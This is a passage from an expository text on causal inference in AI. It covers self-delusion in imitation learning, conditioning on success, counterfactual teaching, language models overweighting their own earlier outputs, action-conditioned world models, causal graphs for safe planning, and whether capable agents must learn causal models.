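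The history then contains the model's own choices, which the model treats as if they were the expert's. As a result, it takes its own action as evidence about hidden facts that did not influence the choice, an error called self-delusion. Ortega and Daniel Braun pointed out the underlying problem in 2010, and Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues worked out its consequences in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

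### Two boxes

Their example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Suppose we record many games, noting only which box the expert opened and what was inside, and train a model on these records.

Let Θ be the box with the prize and A the box opened. If we watch the expert open box 1, Bayes' theorem gives

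P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1,

so we should expect a prize. Now let the model play. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 0.5, and it happens to sample box 1. If it updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it will predict a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain if it had sampled box 2. In fact it will win half the time.

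The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which deletes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = 0.5.

The probability of winning is therefore 0.5 as well. The error doesn't depend on the expert being infallible. If the expert opens the right box only 80 per cent of the time, conditioning gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8,

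while intervening still gives 0.5. The better the expert, the more the imitator overestimates its chances.

In this game the frog soon corrects the mistake, but in longer tasks the mistake can survive the evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and plays each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the imitator begins with a probability of 20 per cent for each machine, tries machine 3, and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is best falls to

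0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08.

If it conditions on its choice, the probability rises:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33.

Choosing a machine multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, and losing only divides them by three. Each attempt therefore makes the chosen machine look better relative to the others, even if it loses every time. In one run of 20 attempts, the conditioning imitator played machine 3 nineteen times, although machine 1 was the best. It settled on a wrong machine in two of its three published runs, while the intervening imitator ended up playing mostly the right one in all three of its runs.

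Language models can make the same mistake when generating text. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose the model gave Maxwell a probability of 30 per cent, and that people who name an author in such a sentence are right 95 per cent of the time. If the model then treats the name as a person's statement, it will continue as if Maxwell were 95 per cent likely to be the author, though it has gained no evidence to raise the probability above 30 per cent. Ortega and colleagues correct this by inferring what the writer knew only from the words that people supplied, leaving out the model's own. They expect the correction to matter little when the words people supplied are informative, and a great deal when they are ambiguous.

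### The direction has to come from somewhere

The calculation for the two boxes assumed that the prize was in place before the choice. Ortega and colleagues stress that if the action comes first, the same formula gives the opposite answer. Suppose the expert names a box and an assistant then puts the prize in it. The records would be identical, because the expert's box would always contain the prize. But no arrow now points into the choice, so there is nothing to delete, and the assistant will follow the model's choice as faithfully as the expert's:

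P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = 1.

The certainty that was a delusion in the first game is correct in the second. The records can't show which game the model is playing, just as the measurements of A and B couldn't show which caused the other. The do-operator therefore protects a model from self-delusion only if someone has already supplied the causal direction.

Price advises Coco to compare himself with people who decide as he does, which suggests that the relevant statistics here are those for choices made the way the model's is. The expert's choices match the prize's location because the expert knows where it is, whereas the model's choice is drawn at random without that information. Choices made without it find the prize half the time in the first game and every time in the second. Anyone could check this, but only by having someone who doesn't know where the prize is play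 the games.

### Asking for success

Engineers can also turn a predictor into an agent by asking it for a good result. A Decision Transformer, a type of model introduced in 2021, learns from sequences that include the reward obtained. Users then enter a high reward, and the model generates actions that would go with that reward. Ortega and colleagues point out that this has the same flaw, because choosing the goal is itself an action. Entering a high reward provides no information about the world, but the model treats it as evidence that hidden circumstances are favourable.

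Suppose traders can take a safe $50 each day or make a deal that pays $100 on one day in ten and nothing on the others. We train a model on records of traders who knew which days were good and made the deal only then, so every recorded deal paid $100. If we ask the model for $100 and it isn't told which days are good, it will make the deal every day and earn $10 a day on average instead of the safe $50. This would be reasonable if less than $100 were useless to us, but not if we just wanted to make more money.

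Douglas and colleagues use a card game to show that conditioning on success can mislead even when nothing in the environment is hidden. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

Now train a model on people who play at random. Those who start with a diamond go on to win a quarter of the time, and those who start with a heart win half the time. Among the winners, then,

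P(diamond first | win) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3.

A model that imitates the winners starts with a heart two times in three. If it started with a diamond instead, it would play two more diamonds and always win, because every winner who started with a diamond played two more. The model wins only two-thirds of its games because its first move reflects mistakes that random players make later in the game but it would not. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It differs from self-delusion, in which a model draws false conclusions about the state of the environment, because here the model chooses as though a less competent player were going to finish the game.

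### When conditioning does no harm

Conditioning on an action often gives the same answer as intervening on it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) states that the two agree if the agent conditions on the full state as well as on its action, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. For example, if a label shows which box has the prize, the agent's choice of box provides no further evidence about where the prize is. The tickle defence of evidential decision theory relies on the same fact.

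The agent doesn't always need to see everything. *WhatIf* (2026), which deals with robots that manipulate objects, proves that

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, do(action))

for every combination of history and action that the data cover, provided that no unrecorded factor influences both the recorded actions and what follows. Hidden facts may still make the next state uncertain. They cause confounding only if they also influenced the choice of action. If the expert in the game with the boxes had been guessing too, the records would contain as many frogs as prizes, and both calculations would give 0.5.

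So the error depends on whether the person or program that produced the data had information that the model lacks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes this mismatch in Pearl's terms. Demonstrations show what happens when the expert acts, but an imitator has to predict what happens when its own policy replaces the expert's. Anything the expert saw but the imitator can't see becomes a confounder.

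Designers can create such a confounder by accident. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) discusses models that predict a later result from a starting state and a list of actions, without the observations in between. If a driver brakes on seeing a pedestrian, such a model will learn that braking goes with pedestrians in the road. It may then predict that a car braking on an empty road is about to meet one. The information was available, because the driver saw the pedestrian, but the designers left it out of the model.

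A model can also go wrong when it has too much information. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) compares self-delusion with causal confusion. The usual example of causal confusion is a driving model that can see the brake light on the dashboard. In the recordings, the light is on whenever the driver is already braking, so the model may learn to brake because the light is on. It would then be treating a sign of the driver's last action as a reason to repeat it, when a hazard in the road explains both the light and the braking.

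### Letting the model act during training

If the trouble is that the records contain only the expert's choices, the obvious remedy is to add some of the model's own. Ortega and colleagues propose a way of doing this with the expert's help, which they call counterfactual teaching:

1. Draw a task at random and show its hidden facts to the expert, but not to the model.
2. Have the model give probabilities for the expert's next action, then sample its own action from them.
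3. Ask the expert what they would have done at this point, and penalise the model according to how little probability it gave that answer.
4. Let the environment respond to the model's action, and penalise the model in the same way if it predicted the response badly.
5. Add the model's action and the response to the history, discard the expert's answer, and repeat.

The proof that this works depends on the action probabilities cancelling in Bayes' theorem. They cancel because, in the resulting histories, the model chose every action from probabilities that depended only on what it had already seen, so they are the same whatever the hidden facts are. A model that learns to predict these histories as well as possible will therefore treat its past actions as interventions and its observations as evidence.

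In 1,000 training games with the boxes, the model would open box 1 about 500 times and find the prize in about 250 of them. If an assistant put the prize in the chosen box after the choice, the model would find it every time it opened box 1. The model can therefore learn the causal direction that the formula needed from the results of its own actions, without a label for which game it is in. This fits the perspectivalist idea that agents learn about causes by acting. But it doesn't suggest that the direction varies between agents, since any player who knew as little about the prize's location would get the same results.

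The remedy requires an expert who is available during training, because recorded demonstrations alone are not enough. Suppose the model opens box 1 in a game where the recorded expert opened box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 1, and we can't switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 1, because the prize was in box 1 in all of those. Ortega and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations won't help without some assumptions about the confounder.

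Douglas and colleagues show that a model can correct this error without the expert if it can try its actions and see the results. In their padlock game, a player flips 15 switches one at a time until they match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and five vary. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so a small model trained on their games treated its own guesses at the five varying digits as correct. The researchers then trained it further on games it had played itself, with the failures marked. Their measure of delusion, the gap between the model's probability that the padlock was open and the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because it still lacked the full code.

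They also prove that repeated training of this kind removes predictor-policy incoherence in the limit, for finite games that end in either success or failure. In the card game, each round of training on the model's own wins doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a model that was asked to win and moved first scored 0.71 before training and 0.83 after two rounds, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must.

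The model must learn from the results of its actions, not just from a record of them. The padlock model improved because someone checked whether the padlock had opened. Ortega and colleagues warn that if engineers train a language model on web text that includes its predecessor's output, the training will only confirm the predecessor's delusions.

### A teacher who knows more

Some current methods for training language models resemble counterfactual teaching, in that a better-informed teacher comments on what the student actually did. One example is on-policy self-distillation, which Robert and Qader (2026) review in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. A model answers a problem, and a second copy of the model, which is given the solution, produces its own probabilities for each token of that answer. The first copy then adjusts its probabilities towards those of the second.

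Robert and Qader warn that the student may come to rely on the solution, which it won't have when it is in use. *DAPD* (2026) finds that the method encourages "confident predictions without the information that supports them". The problem diminished when the researchers gave both sides of the comparison a completed answer. This suggests that a well-informed teacher can create false confidence when training doesn't bring the student to the best possible predictions given what it can see. The proof for counterfactual teaching assumes that the student does reach those predictions, so the finding doesn't contradict it.

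Even ideal training can't pass on information the student can't see. In an example from *PAST* (2026), a student writes a string of random binary digits and succeeds only if they are all the same. With ten digits, it succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time. The teacher knows the student's last digit in advance and would write that digit ten times, so it would always succeed. But the student can't see that digit in advance, so to the student the teacher's advice is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every position. The student already gives each a probability of 0.5, so it learns nothing.

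*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has a stronger model take over from the student model at a random point in a task and finish it. This gives the student examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. It would only partly fix self-delusion, because if the stronger model knew something hidden from the student, its actions after the switch would still reveal it.

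### Do language models do this?

Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models for later work, and direct tests from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Such a test would train a language model on the behavior of experts who knew a hidden fact, let the model act without knowing that fact, and compare its confidence with its results. The closest experiments test whether models give too much weight to what they have already done.

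*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes the experiment closest to the slot machines. The experiment gave language models histories of a game with ten options, in which a random process had chosen the actions and one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. Because the repetition was random, it was no evidence that the action was good. Yet the more often an action appeared, the more strongly a small model, Gemma2 2B, favoured it, even when its rewards were low. The larger Gemma2 27B avoided this error, although it explored too little.

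Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let them change their answer. The second prompt either showed or hid the first answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. When the model received no advice, it had no new information and so no reason to become more confident in its first answer. Yet its confidence rose by about 21 percentage points on average when that answer was visible, and hardly changed when it was hidden. In an easier task, the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had planted, so it wasn't simply copying.

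This looks like self-delusion, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. But the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size. That doesn't fit Ortega and colleagues' account, in which a model goes wrong because it can't distinguish its own words from other people's. Gemma could distinguish them, and it gave its own words more weight.

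*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar difference between a model's own text and other text. On average, models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own output that they could correct in text from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after an error often prompted a correction. This suggests another explanation, that models continue past their errors because they have seen few texts in which writers correct themselves, and not because they infer something false about a hidden fact.

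In Sinha, Arun and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models kept a running total by looking up and adding one number each turn. The researchers planted errors in the record of earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the more often the models got a later step wrong. This happened even with models of more than 200 billion parameters. The case is more like the card game than the one where an expert had hidden knowledge, because a careless author would produce a history full of mistakes, and the models continue as that author would.

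Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that these models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at a task rather than for continuing a text plausibly. If that is the reason, the result supports Douglas and colleagues' remedy. The second is that the models worked out each step afresh, without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped ordinary models too, so the reasoning models may have avoided the effect by ignoring their past actions, whether or not they had learned that those actions were their own.

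## Do trained world models predict the effects of actions?

An imitator has to predict both what an expert would do next and how the environment would respond. Engineers often train a separate model for the second task, called a world model, which predicts what an environment will do next, often given an action. A planner can use a world model to compare actions before trying any of them. For example, a robot might simulate a hundred ways of pushing a block and carry out the one predicted to leave the block closest to its target. This works only if the model correctly predicts what each push would do, including pushes that nobody has tried from that position.

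*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive models, which learn from observations alone how scenes usually unfold, from action-conditioned models, which also receive an action. The actions usually come from a log, such as a record of a robot's motor commands. Most video has no such log, so some models infer a substitute, called a latent action, from the video.

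Let o be what an agent has observed so far, a its action, and o′ what it observes next. A forward model gives P(o′ | o, a), the probable result of an action. An inverse model gives P(a | o, o′), the action that probably led to a result. Zhu points out that both can be derived from the same joint distribution over actions and observations, so engineers can train one network to predict in either direction. As with A and B, the joint distribution doesn't identify the cause. That information comes from the log, which has time-stamps and marks which entries are actions.

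Passive models are trained without action labels. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) applies a standard result of causal inference to them: without interventions or further assumptions, accurate prediction of what happened does not determine what would have happened under a different action.

### Actions inferred from video

To infer latent actions, engineers typically train two networks together. An encoder turns two successive video frames into a short code, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and the code. Because the code is too short to contain the whole second frame, it tends to carry whatever the decoder could not have predicted from the first frame alone, which engineers hope will be the action.

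However, other things also make the next frame hard to predict. Suppose a robot arm moves left or right at random at each step, and a lamp behind it is randomly on or off, independently of the arm. The arm's movement changes 200 pixels and the lamp changes 2,000, all by the same amount. If the code has only one bit, the encoder will reduce the error most by recording the lamp. With two bits it can record both, but nothing will show which part of the code represents the arm's movement.

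A planner that chose among these codes could treat the lamp as something it controls. If its goal required a bright picture, it could pick a code for "lamp on", and the model would predict that the lamp comes on, even though no movement of the arm would turn it on.

The mistake arises because the encoder is an inverse model: it infers the code from the outcome, so the code can mix what an agent did with what merely happened at the same time. Kim describes latent actions as what an agent can make happen, but reconstructing video does not guarantee this. A few recordings that include motor commands would help, because only the arm's part of the code would vary with the commands. They would not help if the lamp came on whenever the arm moved left, because the lamp's part would then vary with the commands too. The order of the frames shows which changes came first, but not which ones the agent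 caused.

### When the log makes the action redundant

Recorded actions avoid this mixture, but a model that receives them may hardly use them. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and let π(a | s) be the probability that whoever produced the data chose a in state s. In the data as a whole, the next state then has probability

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da.

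Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that a trained model T̂ can fit such data while effectively ignoring the action it receives:

T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s).

A world model can ignore the action and still have a low average error in situations where the recorded agent nearly always did the same thing. In Push-T, a standard task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. When the agent is far from the block, the expert in the recordings nearly always moves towards it. Suppose the expert moves 1 centimetre towards the block 98 per cent of the time and 1 centimetre away 2 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts the average movement, 0.96 centimetres towards the block, has a mean squared error of only 0.08 on these recordings. But if a planner uses the model to predict the effect of backing away, the prediction is wrong by almost 2 centimetres.

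This problem arises because the data contain very few examples of backing away. It is not self-delusion, because no hidden fact influenced the expert's choice.

Nam and colleagues tested for the problem by changing the goals but keeping the physics the same. They built eight variants of four standard tasks, including Avoid-T, in which the agent must keep away from the block. The individual positions and movements in the variants were familiar from the original tasks, but many of their combinations were rare. They trained five world models on images from the original tasks only. They also trained three simpler predictors that received the objects' true positions instead of images.

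Even when given the true positions, the predictors did worse in every variant that required precise contact between objects. Their prediction errors there were often ten to a thousand times as large as in the original tasks. In variants where the agent only had to move through free space, they planned as well as before or better. The models that worked from images deteriorated more. In one free-space variant, they predicted more accurately than in the original task but planned worse, so prediction error was a poor guide to how useful they were.

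Nam and colleagues tested whether the models were ignoring the action by keeping a state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others, and measuring how much the prediction changed on average. In all four environments, the prediction changed less in the regions where the goal had most constrained the experts' behaviour. This fits the formula, but doesn't show how much of the failure the formula explains. A correct prediction can also be insensitive to the action, for instance when the agent is stuck against a wall. The predictors given true positions planned well in Avoid-T although they had learned from the same one-sided recordings, so the image models' failure there must partly reflect how they represent the scene.

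Each model in these experiments receives a state and a labelled action from the log and has to predict a later state. The causal direction is already given in this setup, so the experiments don't test whether a model can discover it. The model has to learn how much difference the action makes.

### Running the same moment twice

A log records only one action and its result for each moment, but a simulator can also show what another action would have done. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the complete state of a simulation, including its random numbers, and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, which is usually to do nothing. Everything else is the same, so any difference between the two runs is due to the choice of action. The researchers then train a world model to predict this difference as well as the outcome.

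One experiment used a small artificial system to test whether a model can find where an action enters the system. Four objects form a ring, and a push on one object passes to the next. Three other variables play no part in this, but they are strongly correlated with the action in the training data. The correlation is reversed in the test data.

| How the model handles the action | Identifies the pushed object | Error in predicted outcome | Error in predicted difference |
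|---|---|---|---|
| The action can influence everything at once | gives no answer | 0.0027 | 0.0004 |
| The action must enter at one variable | 0% of cases | 0.0086 | 0.0100 |
| The same, with training on which variables respond immediately | 99.95% of cases | 0.0034 | 0.0009 |

All three models in the table learned from the differences between paired runs. Choosing among them by prediction error would favor the one that does not represent where the action enters. Forcing the action to enter at a single variable did not help by itself, because the model then selected an irrelevant variable in every test case. Using the immediate responses seems to have corrected this, but Resani and Shi also changed how sharply the model selects a variable and did not test that change separately.

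They then used timing to trace how the push spreads. If object B starts to respond one time step after object A, the training treats A as a possible cause of B's response. With this information, the model recovered exactly the four links of the ring.

Whether a trained world model predicts the effects of actions depends on how often the system records a frame. If two stages happen between frames, a chain in which A moves B and B moves C looks the same as a fork in which A moves both. Resani and Shi tested a model on a ring of six objects, increasing the number of stages between frames. The model's score for finding direct links, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.999 to 0.337. Its prediction error stayed between 0.0103 and 0.0105, so nobody could have detected its mistakes about the causal links from that error.

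The direction of the links therefore comes from the order of events, as in Pearl's theorem about time order. The paired runs also have a direction built in, because Resani and Shi keep the past fixed, change the action and let the future vary. This is one of the two ways of intervening that Price distinguishes, and they use it because they want to know what a robot could achieve.

The method also helped with images, though less consistently. Resani and Shi continued training an existing world model on 10,000 paired runs of Push-T, while a control model received the same runs as separate examples. Learning from the differences between paired runs reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4 per cent, measured in each model's internal representation. The results were mixed when the researchers measured the block's actual movement. For pairs in which the block moved, the error was 3 per cent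 higher than the control's on a new set of actions drawn at random from the expert's, but 13.5 per cent lower when the models were trained and tested on natural sequences of expert actions.

In a simulation of a robot finger pushing a block, training on differences from the beginning reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20 per cent when mass and friction changed, but raised the error in predicted outcomes by about half. Adding the differences only at the end of training avoided this increase and still reduced the effect error by 13 per cent. The main obstacle to wider use is that nobody can restore a real environment, such as a kitchen, to exactly the state it was in before.

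### Predicting the same moment twice

A model can predict the same moment twice, even when nobody can rerun it. *CAER* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide which parts of a video a model should learn most from. Engineers usually train video models to reduce the average error over the whole picture, most of which is background. A model can therefore have a low average error and still be wrong about the few regions where a gripper touches a cup.

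During training, the model makes a prediction from the same noisy clip with the action and without it. If S is the size of the difference in a region, the error in that region receives the weight

ρ = S / (average of S over all regions).

The weights always average 1, so the method redistributes emphasis among regions without increasing the total. Suppose a clip has 100 regions, and S is 10 in four of them and 0.25 in the rest. The average S is 0.64, and dividing by it gives the four regions a weight of about 15.6 each and the others about 0.39. The four regions together then have 62.5 per cent of the total weight, instead of the 4 per cent they would have if all regions were weighted equally. Fang and colleagues hide the action in a tenth of the training examples, and weight all regions equally there, so that the model can also predict without an action.

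They trained the same 5-billion-parameter video model with and without the weighting in four settings. With the weighting, the overall score rose in all four, from 57.7 to 61.8 and from 62.4 to 63.1 on two robot tasks, from 0.641 to 0.661 for camera movements, and from 0.742 to 0.775 for video that follows a sequence of poses. But some measures fell. On the second robot task, the accuracy of predicted trajectories, which matters a good deal for control, fell from 0.278 to 0.261.

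Fang and colleagues call their method causal but say that the comparison is not an intervention in Pearl's sense. The noisy clip is a blurred version of what happened after the action, so it contains traces of the action's effects. Hiding the action from the model is therefore like supposing that Nixon never pressed the button while leaving the missiles in the air. If a cup's new position is visible through the noise, the model may predict it equally well with or without the action, in which case S will be small even though the action moved the cup.

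The method can also make the opposite error. A driver's braking is evidence of a pedestrian, so hiding the braking may change the prediction for the part of the picture where the pedestrian would be. The weighting will then emphasise something that the braking did not cause. Such errors may do little harm, since the method needs only a rough ranking of regions. But a large S shows only that the prediction depends on the input labelled as an action. The comparison does not test the causal direction, which comes from the label and the order of the frames.

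### Does an explicit causal graph help?

Instead of leaving a general network to learn what actions do, engineers can build a world model around a causal graph. Madapathi tested whether this makes an agent safer, using seven artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables. A planner simulates six possible actions three steps ahead, rejects those it predicts to be unsafe, and picks the best of the rest or declines to act. Because some systems are harder than others, the results use a relative measure,

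(v − v₀) / (v₁ − v₀),

where v is the planner's rate of unsafe outcomes, v₀ is the rate for a planner that knows the true system, and v₁ is the rate for a planner that assumes actions change nothing. Lower is safer. If v₀ is 10 per cent and v₁ is 30 per cent, for example, a result of 0.25 means an unsafe outcome 15 per cent of the time.

| Model used by the planner | 10 variables, actions on one | 10 variables, actions on two | 20 variables, actions on one | 20 variables, actions on two |
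|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph over observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best general network | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal graph over learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Every action in training set only one variable, so actions on two were new to all the models. The graph over observed variables had its most reliable advantage on these new actions, probably because it learns a separate mechanism for each variable and can combine them in new ways. With 10 variables and actions on one, its difference from the best general network could be due to chance. The planner also made the task easier for the networks in the table by setting the chosen variables to their new values itself, so the networks only had to predict what followed.

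The graph over learned variables did worst because a network had constructed its variables from the observations, and setting the third of these need not correspond to setting the third real variable. The model was therefore often predicting the effects of the wrong intervention. With the right variables, an explicit do-operation made little difference. The model with one scored 0.25, and a version that had to learn from data what setting a variable does scored 0.26.

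Madapathi also withdraws a claim from an earlier version of the study that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold. That model had learned a graph with no arrows. It could still pass the old test, which only required predicting that a variable set to a dangerous value would be dangerous, not predicting indirect effects. In the new study, the model recovered the true graph exactly in all 15 runs with 10 variables. It had to learn which variables were connected but not the arrows' direction in time, because the design only allows arrows from one time step to the next.

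Agents built on language models rarely have such a tidy list of variables. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) treats each tool or service an agent uses, such as a shop's payment or shipping system, as a module. The paper's system, CausalCompose, records what changes in other modules after an action in one, and uses the links it finds to predict the effects of the agent's next action. Song and Cai tested it on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on customer service for a shop and an airline (τ-bench).

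| World model | Household tasks | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Predicts from usual sequences of events | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Has the true causal structure | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

A model of the usual sequences was worse than no world model in two of the three cases. Having the true causal structure was not enough to get the best results, so the graph alone can't explain CausalCompose's advantage. The system also checks whether each proposed action's prerequisites are met and has the agent revise the action if they aren't, which may help as much as better prediction. In another test, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of an agent with the true structure from 45 to 75 per cent without changing that structure. Song and Cai warn against reading such results as precise rankings. With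 only 134 household tasks, a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

The result is cleaner in their artificial system, where a model trained on observations had a squared error of 0.043 when a hidden factor had no influence on the outcome. The error rose to 16.3 as the factor's influence grew, while a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.040 throughout. This comparison shows how much causal knowledge can improve predictions, but not how an agent could acquire it.

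CausalCompose infers the direction and delay of a link by looking for an action in one module followed by a response in another. Song and Cai prove that enough checks will find the real links, but their theorem doesn't limit the number of false ones. Their formal rule accepts a link after a single successful check. Suppose each check has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real link. Twenty checks will then miss it only about 1 per cent of the time. But if coincidence produces a matching response in 5 per cent of checks, the rule will accept a false link about 64 per cent of the time after twenty checks.

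### A cause and its readout

When two things change at the same moment, timing can't show which one an action changed directly. Suppose that in one machine a switch starts a pump, and a warning light is on whenever the pump is running. In another, the switch turns on the light, and a sensor runs the pump whenever the light is on. An agent that only flips the switch will see the pump and the light come on together in both machines. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, prove that if two equally likely systems produce the same data but differ in what the action directly changes, any learning method that has only that data will get the direct effect wrong half the time on average.

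Causal Core is a memory system that stores an effect only after comparing an action's results with those of a reference action and running several further tests. One test excludes any variable that can be calculated from the others, unless some action has separated them. The pump and the light predict each other perfectly, so the test would exclude both until the agent found an action that separates them. For example, it could unscrew the bulb, which would leave the pump running in the first machine but stop it in the second.

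Zhang and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. They trained a simple classifier to read facts about causes from the model's internal activity, then applied it to new families of artificial systems. The classifier scored 95.8 per cent on mechanisms of the original kind and 84.7 per cent when the names changed, but only 58.3 per cent when the delay between action and effect changed. A rule that compared paired results found every changed delay, but wrongly classed 94.4 per cent of synchronised readouts as direct effects. Adding Causal Core's tests reduced this to 5.6 per cent and still found every delay. The improvement came from fresh evidence and an external memory, so it doesn't show that the language model itself could distinguish a cause from its readout.

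Causal Core also tested TD-MPC2, a published world model for controlling simulated bodies. A decoder that read the model's internal state predicted with 91.9 per cent accuracy whether a motor would increase or decrease a measurement. Reversing one motor reduced accuracy for that motor to 5.7 per cent, which suggests that the model had learned the old effect well and the decoder kept predicting it. Causal Core's method checked in five states whether each motor's effect was the same or reversed. It found the reversed motor in all nine runs and restored accuracy to 94.8 per cent. Retraining the whole decoder on the same evidence restored accuracy only to 69.4 per cent and more than doubled the error for effects that had not changed.

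The motor test was easier than the pump and light because the decoder was given which input was the motor command and which numbers were later measurements. It only had to detect that an effect had changed sign. With a synchronised readout, the agent has to find an action that separates two variables, then judge which one the action changed directly. Zhang and colleagues could check the answers in their artificial systems because they had written the equations.

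## Must a capable agent contain a causal model?

Experiments on trained models show what those models have learned. Some theorists ask whether every agent that performs well enough must have learned a causal model, however its designers built it. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But their theorem showed only that at least one of the best regulators responds to each state in a fixed way, and a regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a result much closer to Conant and Ashby's claim.

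Their agent makes a single decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on variables in the environment. These variables form a causal graph that includes all their common causes. Local interventions then change the environment, each altering a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. The rule might fix the variable at a constant, add 2 to it, or swap its two possible values. The agent is told which change has occurred, or how probable several changes are, and decides without further training. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

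The theorem covers tasks in which the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. For almost all such tasks, if the agent has no regret under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors shrink roughly in proportion to the regret.

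### Finding the arrow from an agent's bets

"Determine" here means that an investigator who knows the variables and the payoffs could work out the model by asking the agent what it would do under various changes. Suppose a room is warm half the time, and a thermometer reads "high" or "low" correctly 80 per cent of the time. An agent that can see neither must choose between two bets. One pays $1 if the room is warm, and the other pays $1 if the thermometer reads low. Past records of the room and the thermometer fit a causal arrow in either direction equally well.

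The investigator tells the agent that, with probability q, someone has cooled the room, and that otherwise someone has warmed the room and fixed the reading at high. If the room's temperature influences the reading, a cooled room gives a low reading 80 per cent of the time. The bet on a low reading is then worth 0.8q dollars, and the bet on a warm room is worth 1 − q. They are equally good when

0.8q = 1 − q, or q = 5/9 ≈ 0.56.

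The agent should bet on a warm room when q is below 5/9 and on a low reading when q is above it. An investigator who doesn't know the probability that a cooled room gives a low reading can find it by raising q gradually until the agent changes its bet. A switch at 5/9 implies a probability of (1 − 5/9)/(5/9) = 0.8. If the temperature had no influence on the reading, the probability would be 0.5 and the switch would come at 2/3.

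Repeating this with other changes shows which way the arrow points.

| With probability q, someone | Otherwise, someone | Switch if room → reading | Switch if reading → room |
|---|---|---|---|
| cools the room | warms the room and sets the reading high | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| warms the room | cools the room and sets the reading low | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| sets the reading low | warms the room and sets the reading high | 0.67 | 0.56 |
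| sets the reading high | cools the room and sets the reading low | 0.67 | 0.56 |

An agent with some regret reveals the probability less precisely. With a regret of up to 5 cents of expected payoff, it could switch anywhere between 0.53 and 0.58 in the top row, so the investigator could place the probability only between about 0.71 and 0.89. With a regret of at most 1 cent, the range narrows to 0.78–0.82. Weak causal influences can therefore disappear from the recovered graph.

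With more variables, the proof starts with those that affect the payoff directly and works back to their causes. The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases. For example, a factor might change how widely an outcome varies but not its average. An agent that cares only about the average would decide the same way whatever happened to that factor, so its decisions couldn't reveal the factor's influence.

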